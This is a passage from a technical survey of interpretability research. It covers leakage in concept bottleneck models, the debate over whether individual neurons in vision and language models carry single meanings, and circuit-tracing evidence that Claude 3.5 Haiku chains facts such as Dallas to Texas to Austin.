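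| Bottleneck | All concepts right | Species right | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 53 minutes |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 53 minutes |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 53 minutes |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 hours |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4.6 hours |

The model in the third row almost never gets the whole list of concepts right, yet it names the species as well as nearly any other model, so its concept layer isn't really a bottleneck. The model in the last row predicts each concept using the ones before it, so it can learn that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. This design almost closes the gap in accuracy, and correcting its concepts works well. However, some of the improvement may come from f, which was a two-layer network in the hard models and only a linear layer in the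 soft ones.

Hard concepts can't supply information missing from the concept list, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabeled yes-or-no units, 100 of them for the bird data. Accuracy recovered and corrections still worked. A second small network can estimate the side channel's contents from the named concepts alone, so a user can choose between a more accurate answer and one based only on those concepts. However, the extra units may be impossible to interpret, and on a set of hospital records the full system took about 19 times as long to train as a soft bottleneck.

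Other remedies try to remove extra information from the units' values. Mahinpei and colleagues tested one that removes correlations between units and found that each unit still revealed the others' concepts, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. They also found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts could capture a good deal about the digits. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty for any information a unit carries beyond its own concept. This addresses the problem directly, but if the list of concepts is incomplete, it also removes information the model needs for the right answer.

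### Concepts as vectors

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, went the other way and gave each concept more room. Their model computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, for every concept in an image. One, c⁺, is for the concept being present, and the other, c⁻, is for its being absent. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present and passes on the mixture

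p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.

If c⁺ for "large" is (2, 0), c⁻ is (−1, 1) and p is 0.1, the mixture is (−0.7, 0.9). If a person corrects the concept to "present", the model passes on (2, 0) instead. During training, the program makes such corrections at random so that f learns to respond to them.

The model computes both vectors afresh for every image, so a correction no longer destroys the extra information. Another large bird might have a c⁺ of (1.6, 0.7), and the difference could help to identify its species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the model is at least as accurate as ordinary networks, even with few labelled concepts, and that corrections raise its accuracy more than they do in a plain bottleneck. However, f takes the vector as its input, and although a person can read p, nobody can say what 1.6 or 0.7 means.

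*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. In one training run each, a plain bottleneck scored 0.052 and the embedding model scored 0.098. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and hardly uses its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that a model reasons with its concepts.

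*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. An independently trained bottleneck with only 22 of the bird concepts identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same 22 units and 500 unlabelled ones reached 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the larger model with an extra penalty for errors made when all 22 concepts were set to their true values. The penalty kept corrections effective, and the model predicted the concepts about as well as the independent one.

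Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted units for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. In another test, the penalty made ordinary hidden units line up fairly well with the concepts, even without a reward for matching the concept labels.

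This is a good argument for using such models when accuracy matters most, but a weaker defence of their explanations. The top five weights may agree while the 500 unlabelled units, each with a small weight, determine many of the answers, and the extra 26 percentage points must come from outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a hard bottleneck, whose answer depends only on its predicted concepts, even when the answer is poor.

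### A rule for each input

The Deep Concept Reasoner, presented in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), is designed to keep the accuracy of embeddings while giving answers that people can check. It uses the embeddings only to build a rule, then applies that rule to the concepts' truth values, which are fuzzy like those of IBM's logical neurons.

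For each possible answer, two small networks take each concept's embedding as input. The first outputs the concept's role, which is 1 if the rule should include the concept as it stands and 0 if it should include its negation. The second outputs the concept's relevance, which is 1 to keep the concept and 0 to leave it out. The rule joins the remaining concepts and negations with "and".

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a banana and the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". The table shows their rule applied to slightly uncertain truth values.

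| Concept | Truth value | Role | Relevance | Condition in the rule | Value of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |
| Round | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | not round | 0.9 |
| Yellow | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | yellow | 0.8 |

The model uses a fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smallest value among its conditions. An irrelevant concept gets the value 1, so it can't lower the result. The rule "not round and yellow" gives 0.8 for "banana" because 0.8 is the smaller of the two conditions' values. If the object were round, a person could see at once that the "not round" condition had failed.

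The model produces a separate rule for each input. No single conjunction can express XOR, but the model produced "not c₀ and c₁" for some inputs and "c₀ and not c₁" for others, which together cover XOR. In one case, reading a correct rule revealed that the dataset's label was wrong.

The hardest comparison used pairs of handwritten digits, with only their sum as the label. The Deep Concept Reasoner got 97.4% of the sums right. Four neurosymbolic systems that were given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. The Deep Concept Reasoner had to learn its rules, and for a sum of 17 it learned "the first is 9 and the second is 8" and the reverse. These rules are closer to a table of cases than to an understanding of addition, because they have no variables and don't cover numbers with more digits. Each answer also takes a single step, so the method passes the test of combining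 truth values but does no chaining or binding.

On other datasets it beat interpretable models that used only the concepts' truth values by up to 25 percentage points of AUC. The largest gains came where those truth values didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. This raises a doubt about the rules, because the missing information must enter through the choice of rule.

The embeddings can easily determine the answer before the networks generate a rule that produces it. Suppose the networks correctly classify a round, yellow object as a lemon from its embeddings. They can then generate the rule "not round and yellow" for "banana", which is false for this object. If they misclassify the object as a banana, they can instead generate "round and yellow", which is true. In both cases the model applies the rule faithfully, so the rule describes the last step exactly, but it doesn't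 explain why the networks produced that rule. Barbiero and colleagues admit that the model's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable. They combine the rules from many inputs into one formula per answer, which helps to reveal such inconsistencies but only approximates what the model does.

### Concepts from language models

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of photographs is expensive. Since 2023, several "label-free" methods have avoided this expense by using a language model to suggest the concepts and a model trained on captioned images to score each picture for them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests. The methods also depend on a general-purpose model that works well on the subject, which may not exist for a specialized kind of scan.

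Cheaper labels don't stop leakage, in which a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a unit for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer relate to the pictures, and retraining the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, so any accuracy above that level comes from leakage. A label-free bottleneck leaked strongly because the part that chooses the answer could use information about the class in the exact values of the concept units.

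Other designs put a language model after the bottleneck. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model with fixed weights takes the names and scores of the concepts as input and chooses the answer. A user can correct a concept, delete it or add one that the bottleneck lacked. The language model can use the meaning of a name like "black", whereas an ordinary f would behave the same if someone swapped all the names. But a conventional classifier first uses the scores to shortlist answers, so information hidden in their exact values can still influence the result. The user also can't see how the language model weighs the concepts.

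*CLMN* (2025) builds the role and relevance networks of the Deep Concept Reasoner into a language model that classifies text. According to the paper, predicting from the concept rules alone would probably work badly, because the rules don't make full use of the model's other features. The model therefore uses those features as well, so the rule gives only part of the basis for its answer.

### Checking whether the label holds

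A unit's concept label describes what the unit was trained to predict. High accuracy on that concept shows only that the unit predicts it correctly on similar data, not how it does so or what else its value contains. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced a unit for wing pattern and found that the whole bird did. Similarly, the units for leg colour didn't respond particularly to the legs. The researchers note that such maps can be unreliable, but the result isn't surprising. The bird dataset gives every member of a species the same attributes, so a network can predict the wing pattern correctly by recognizing the species from its head.

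Deliberately setting a unit to the wrong value helps check whether f uses it, because the answer should get worse if it does. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that a bottleneck designed to tie each concept to its own image features lost more accuracy under this test than a concept embedding model did, which suggests that the embedding model had more ways to reach an answer without using its concepts. A model that fails this check could still predict every concept correctly. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) cites earlier evidence that correcting a concept may not affect the answer if the model has learned to send information along other paths.

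Koh and colleagues also tested their bottlenecks on birds with changed backgrounds. For training, they pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths for one cuckoo, and then they switched the backgrounds between species for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. The background was a poor guide to a concept such as black wings, which occur in many species and so appeared on many backgrounds. But the bottleneck's species error was still more than twice its 19.9% on the original photographs, and its concept error rose from 3.1% to 6.9%.

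## Whether neurons in ordinary trained networks stand for single concepts

A concept bottleneck begins with a list of names and trains one unit to match each. Ordinary networks have no such list, so anyone who wants to read their neurons has to guess what each one stands for and then test the guess. Arguments about whether this works often run together three claims:

- A neuron has one meaning, so everything it responds to or contributes falls under one concept.
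- A concept has one neuron, which carries it alone.
- A short description of a neuron's role is good enough to predict what the neuron does.

An excellent description of a neuron may still include two meanings, such as "fires for cats and for the fronts of cars." Several neurons can also share one concept even when each has a single meaning, as when ten neurons each detect curves at a different angle.

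### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The most famous evidence against neurons standing for single concepts is a neuron in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues found responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. But *Curve Detectors* reports that the same network's curve neurons have no meaningful second function, though it takes a family of them to cover every orientation. The deeper layers still seemed full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

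In another example from Olah and colleagues, a car detector in one layer appeared to spread its signal over several neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They took this as a sign of superposition, which might explain why one neuron can respond to several concepts. Under this hypothesis, a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping patterns.

A layer of four neurons could store six concepts, rather than four, if each concept switched on a different pair of neurons. "Dog" could be neurons 1 and 2, "car" 1 and 3, "tree" 1 and 4, "boat" 2 and 3, "cup" 2 and 4, and "shoe" 3 and 4. A later neuron can detect a car by adding up neurons 1 and 3 and firing if the total is 2, because any other single concept gives at most 1. Neuron 1 responds to dogs, cars and trees, which are unrelated. If a dog and a shoe appear together, all four neurons fire and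 every concept seems to be present, so the scheme works only when concepts rarely appear together. Concepts interfere less in larger layers, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

If networks do this, labelling neurons one at a time is hopeless, and researchers must first separate the overlapping patterns. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activity of one layer. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, gives its two steps. In slightly simplified notation, the SAE turns the layer's activity x into a long list of features,

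fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and then rebuilds the activity from them as

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a learned direction in the layer's activity, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training rewards an x̂ close to x and penalizes having many features active at once. For the four-neuron layer, an SAE could learn six features. The "car" feature would have w = (1, 0, 1, 0), b = −1 and d = (1, 0, 1, 0). It outputs 1 for a car and 0 for any other single concept, and the SAE reconstructs each concept's pattern exactly.

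In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) used this method on a small language model and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Raters gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Much of the field then turned from neurons to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

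### The old examples reconsidered

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and helped write the paper on the cat-and-car neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the famous examples were misreadings caused by weak tools and flaws in InceptionV1's architecture.

A Chinese trade-press account, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), explains how the tools could mislead. Researchers used to find out what a neuron detects by generating an image that made it fire as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the generated images tended to fill with fur and whiskers. Cammarata's team required the generated images to produce patterns of activity like those from real photographs, and also looked at what lowers a neuron's output. On this evidence,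 the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car or the spray from a fireboat, and round things lower its output.

The flames and the spray make the V-shape reading fairly convincing, since they have no cat or car features. But Olah and colleagues had looked for a subtle shared feature and found none, and it isn't obvious how a V shape would explain the cat legs they listed. Even if the reading is right, the neuron stands only for a shape, so it can't serve as a symbol for "cat" or "car".

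On the new account, the "dog" neurons in the superposition example detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including cars seen from the front. The signal later passes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination in which the network had supposedly stored the car, and knows of no other published circuit that shows the same pattern.

The essay's best evidence comes from retraining. Retraining a network of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that have since become common, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader concepts rather than combinations of unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one car neuron where a larger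 network had several for different kinds of car.

In a harsher test that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network. One of the ten neurons then covered curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for separate angles, and two others covered circles. If lack of space causes superposition, the neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features, so the result counts against the idea that crowding always produces arbitrary mixtures. It's a weaker test of superposition itself, because superposition helps a network only with concepts that rarely occur together, and curves and circles are common in photographs.

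Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and the process repeats during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Leiphone's example from vision, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and comes to detect other yellow objects, then round things, then dogs in fields of flowers, and finally broccoli.

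These histories make a neuron's mix of concepts less arbitrary, but they don't give it one meaning. Enough small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so the explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. It would be more persuasive if researchers predicted which concept a neuron would respond to next. Even if rapeseed and broccoli are reasonably linked, a rule about rapeseed could not safely use a neuron that also fires for broccoli.

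### One main job per pole

Most of the 2026 work concerns language models. Their neurons sit in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which alternate with the attention units that copy information between positions in the text. In most recent models each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z).

The first factor works as a gate. When g·x is 3, the output is 2.86 times u·x, which gives 5.7 if u·x is 2 and −5.7 if u·x is −2. When g·x is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the output is only −0.28 if u·x is 2. The neuron then multiplies its output a by a vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Because w is fixed after training, the input only determines how large a multiple of w the neuron adds or subtracts.

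Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

A neuron could respond to unrelated topics at its two poles and still count as two successes. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main topic, only 81% of neurons would have one main topic at each pole. The estimate also depends on how weak a response can be and still count. The neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata concedes that the percentage changes with such choices and treats it as a rough guide. It supports the claim that a neuron has one meaning only in a loose sense, where one meaning can include a main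 topic and related topics.

Superposition could also occur in one part of a language model but not another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where space is much tighter. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each all write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition throughout the model would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more space than superposition saved. If that's right, an SAE would still be useful for separating overlapping concepts in the residual stream, but the MLP neurons could be read without one.

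### Predicting what a neuron will do

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes the claims easier to test. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

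The team first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. At a loss of 2, for example, the model gives the correct token a geometric-average probability of about 13.5%, and a 2.9% rise in loss would lower that to about 12.8%. The average rise is small, but rarer skills could have been damaged more.

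This result matters because the strongest firings are also the easiest to explain. It does not show what any neuron means, since a neuron that fires rarely could still fire for unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. That removes one reason for preferring the SAE, but it does not show what the neurons mean either.

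Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong firing and which later ones used the result. They grouped firings with similar roles into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. One concept here means one role in the network's computation, so two texts that look unrelated can fall under the same concept.

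They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model predicted the neuron's output token by token. Replacing the real output with these predictions restored 73% of the restorable damage that came from removing the neuron, at least where the neuron fired strongly.
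- Given the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The comparison with random text is an easy test, since the description "text about Colorado" would pass even if the neuron fired only for Denver. Writing text that sets a new record is much harder. Restoring the damage is the most relevant test because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. All three support the claim that people can describe a neuron's role, but they give less support to the claim that a neuron has one meaning, because a description can list several. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

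### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes when it fires, whereas most earlier work was on what makes it fire. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it provides some evidence from outside Goodfire.

They read output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each slope records how much a number later in the model changes when a number in the middle changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the average shows roughly which words the neuron makes more likely.

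In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes "John" in the output. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description based on them didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so an interpretation of the output at one layer usually holds at another.

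The 1% includes only neurons that promote more than one concept at once. A neuron that adds its vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others could promote cooking terms when adding and legal terms when subtracting, but it wouldn't be counted because it never promotes both together. The result therefore supports the claim that each contribution has one meaning, which is narrower than the claim that each neuron does. The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add very noisy slopes that corrupt the lens's average, and they propose an improved version that mostly discards these slopes.

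Even the John neuron is an odd symbol, because it stands for the name rather than for either person. Something else in the model has to represent which John the text is about.

### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers who group a neuron's inputs still find several meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the passages that most strongly activated each neuron. One agent wrote a broad explanation that kept every plausible cue, and another broke it into simple conditions. A clustering program then grouped conditions with similar wording or meaning. Finally, an agent revised each group's explanation, guided by the correlation between the firing it predicted and the neuron's real firing.

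| Model | Average meanings per neuron, by layer | Score, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.56–0.59 |

Liu and colleagues report that neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have about five meanings each. Shone and Dunlap used a version of the same model and almost never found two unrelated concepts in one contribution. These results are compatible because the two studies count different things. For example, NeuronScope would probably put passages about password cracking and passages about the Gospels into separate groups, giving the John neuron two meanings.

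NeuronScope's counts may also be too high. Its first agent is designed to keep every possible cue, and the method counts five aspects of one topic the same way as five unrelated topics. It could easily count the *Titanic* and steam engines as two meanings, whereas Cammarata would call them one main function with an offshoot. The scores are also moderate. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a neuron's firing, so the descriptions leave out a good deal.

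*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) is a bigger problem for the optimists because its method, ROTATE, doesn't depend on grouping texts. ROTATE scores every word in the model's vocabulary by how strongly a neuron's weights promote it. It then searches for directions close to the original weights in which a few words have extreme scores and the rest have scores near zero.

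Kurtosis measures how much a few words' scores stand out from the rest. It is the average of (z − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, where z is a word's score, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. If half the words score 1 and half score −1, the kurtosis is 1. If one word in a hundred scores 10 and the others score 0, it is about 98. After finding one direction, ROTATE hides the words that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights.

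Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether the directions, which they call channels, describe the real neuron. They had a language model write passages that matched a channel's description and passages that did not. A channel passed if the matching passages activated the neuron significantly more. In the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% for the better of two methods based on SAE features and 25% for random ones. In one layer of Gemma-2, only 46% passed.

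They also removed single channels from a neuron's weights, which suppressed the neuron's response to some inputs and left its response to others intact. This shouldn't happen if a neuron has one indivisible meaning. The experiment shows that neurons can be divided into working parts, but it doesn't establish how many of those parts a person would call separate concepts. Searching 50 times tends to produce many channels whether or not the neuron has many unrelated meanings, and some of the channels may be closely related.

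### Larger models and unfamiliar texts

The Goodfire result on sparse firing came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, finding for each the smallest share of neurons that kept loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

This share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The same happened to a lesser degree in the other families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every token.

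| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that is always on. When inneratom-ai included this group, the same rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

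In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers found that neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers haven't run this check on Goodfire's model. Its choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the same explanation may not apply.

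This evidence weakens the hope that understanding individual neurons will be enough to understand a model. Someone with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have 286,000 labels to consider for each token. The evidence doesn't show that neurons have several meanings, and inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

Another objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so labels have to be accurate outside familiar prose. testingthewaters asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used and lists harder cases to try, including gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also suggests asking whether a neuron's description reveals more about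 the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

The objection applies to most of these studies, since a neuron that fires only for Colorado in ordinary web pages might behave differently in a malicious prompt. It applies less to a neuron's output vector, which is the same for every text, although the rest of the model can still use that vector differently.

Labels can also look convincing when there is nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations for networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative. Tigges and colleagues partly did this by comparing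 neurons with random directions, and inneratom-ai's clustering check has the same purpose.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Potts commented before the follow-up papers, which contain tests, appeared. Hilton's estimate is consistent with all the measurements, because labelling a neuron is a small part of explaining how thousands of them produce an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team has itself moved away from trying to explain whole models piece by piece and now gives priority to work with nearer-term uses in safety (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

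Outsiders can now check neuron labels more easily. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model components, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, an index of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

### Labels with an error margin

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) examine how often neuron labels are wrong in a network that recognizes scenes in photographs. The labels come from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, so nobody has to draw up a short list of candidates by hand.

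Concept induction uses explicit logic to label a neuron. A program compares images that activate the neuron with images that don't, and searches the hierarchy for a class that covers the first group but not the second. If the activating images contain oaks, pines and birches while the others contain lamps and sofas, it can infer "tree" because the hierarchy lists all three as kinds of tree. A person can follow every step of this inference, which isn't possible when a language model proposes the label.

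Dalal and colleagues then test each label for recall, the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, and precision, the share of activating images that contain the concept. Labelling methods usually check only recall, but a neuron that fires for every photograph of the sky may also fire for rivers and skyscrapers.

A neuron's recall can be much higher than its precision. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show the sky, and a neuron fires for 95 of those and for 90 of the others, its recall is 95% but its precision is 95/185, or 51%. When the neuron fires, the photograph shows the sky only about half the time. Dalal and colleagues give each label an error margin to express this kind of uncertainty, and they validated the margins statistically with data from an experiment with online workers.

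They report high recall and precision once the labels include these margins, and results competitive with CLIP-Dissect, a labelling tool based on a model trained on captioned images. They also had GPT-4 propose labels. Concept induction, the logical method, is easier to check, but people found its labels somewhat harder to understand than GPT-4's. Labels written by humans were better than either.

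A neuron's error margin depends on the images used to measure it. If 500 of the 1,000 photographs showed the sky and the neuron fired at the same rates, it would fire for 475 of them and for 50 of the rest. Its precision would rise from 51% to 90%, with no change in the network. A margin measured on city streets could therefore mislead someone who uses the network on photographs of forests.

Error margins are a sensible way to describe neurons that are useful but imperfect. They support the claim that people can describe a neuron's role with a stated chance of error, even if the neuron has more than one meaning. Dalal and colleagues expect individual neurons to respond to various things and the specific information to lie in groups of neurons that fire together. A system that reasons with symbols needs the margin, because a rule such as "if there is sky, the scene is outdoors" is only as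 reliable as the neuron that detects the sky.

### Whether a concept has its own neuron

The studies give much less support to the idea that each concept has its own neuron. InceptionV1 needs a family of neurons to cover curves at every angle. In Cammarata's larger image networks, several neurons divide up the kinds of car that a single neuron handles in a smaller network. Removing any one of these car neurons would leave the others working.

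Facts in language models are even more spread out. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of the group.

A model could represent far more things than it has neurons, without giving any neuron unrelated meanings, by using combinations of neurons. Twenty neurons that each encode one yes-or-no feature can distinguish 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. A model might represent the *Titanic* through neurons for ships, disasters, films and the year 1912, all of which it also uses for other things. Each of those neurons could have one meaning, and the representation of the *Titanic* would still be distributed in the sense that Hinton and his co-authors gave the term in 1986. To apply a rule to it, the model would then have to combine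 several neurons, even if one of them responds more strongly to the *Titanic* than to anything else.

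## How a language model chains facts through its neurons

If a model spreads each fact over several neurons, chaining two facts means passing a result from one group of neurons to another. Researchers have studied this closely using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A language model might work out that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it might have learned from its training text that "Dallas", "state" and "capital" tend to appear with "Austin", and answer without representing Texas at all. Both methods give the right answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to see which one it uses.

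### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They prompted it with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin".

They considered most of Haiku's neurons too polysemantic to interpret, so they used circuit tracing instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces the model's MLP neurons with a larger set of learned units called features. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate what the MLPs do to their input. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

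The researchers then draw a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its connections show how strongly each feature affects the others. They remove the weak nodes and group the remaining features by meaning. Where the features fail to reproduce Haiku's real activity, the graph includes "error nodes" that make up the difference but that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can show what the features pass on, but not why an attention unit copied from one word and not another.

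In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated a group that promotes naming some capital. The Texas features and this group both fed features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the group for naming a capital, and Haiku named other states' capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the group for naming a capital and left "Texas" nearly unchanged. When they directly suppressed the group for naming a capital, Haiku no longer answered with a capital.

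Their best evidence comes from swapping one state's features for another's. They traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas question, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, but a step that takes a state and returns its capital can.

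Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes the result more convincing. But they chose their examples from the cases that worked, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### Scoring a neuron's contribution

Features learned by a second network may not match how the model itself divides up its computation. Arora and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce and Stanford University, therefore looked for the same steps directly in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

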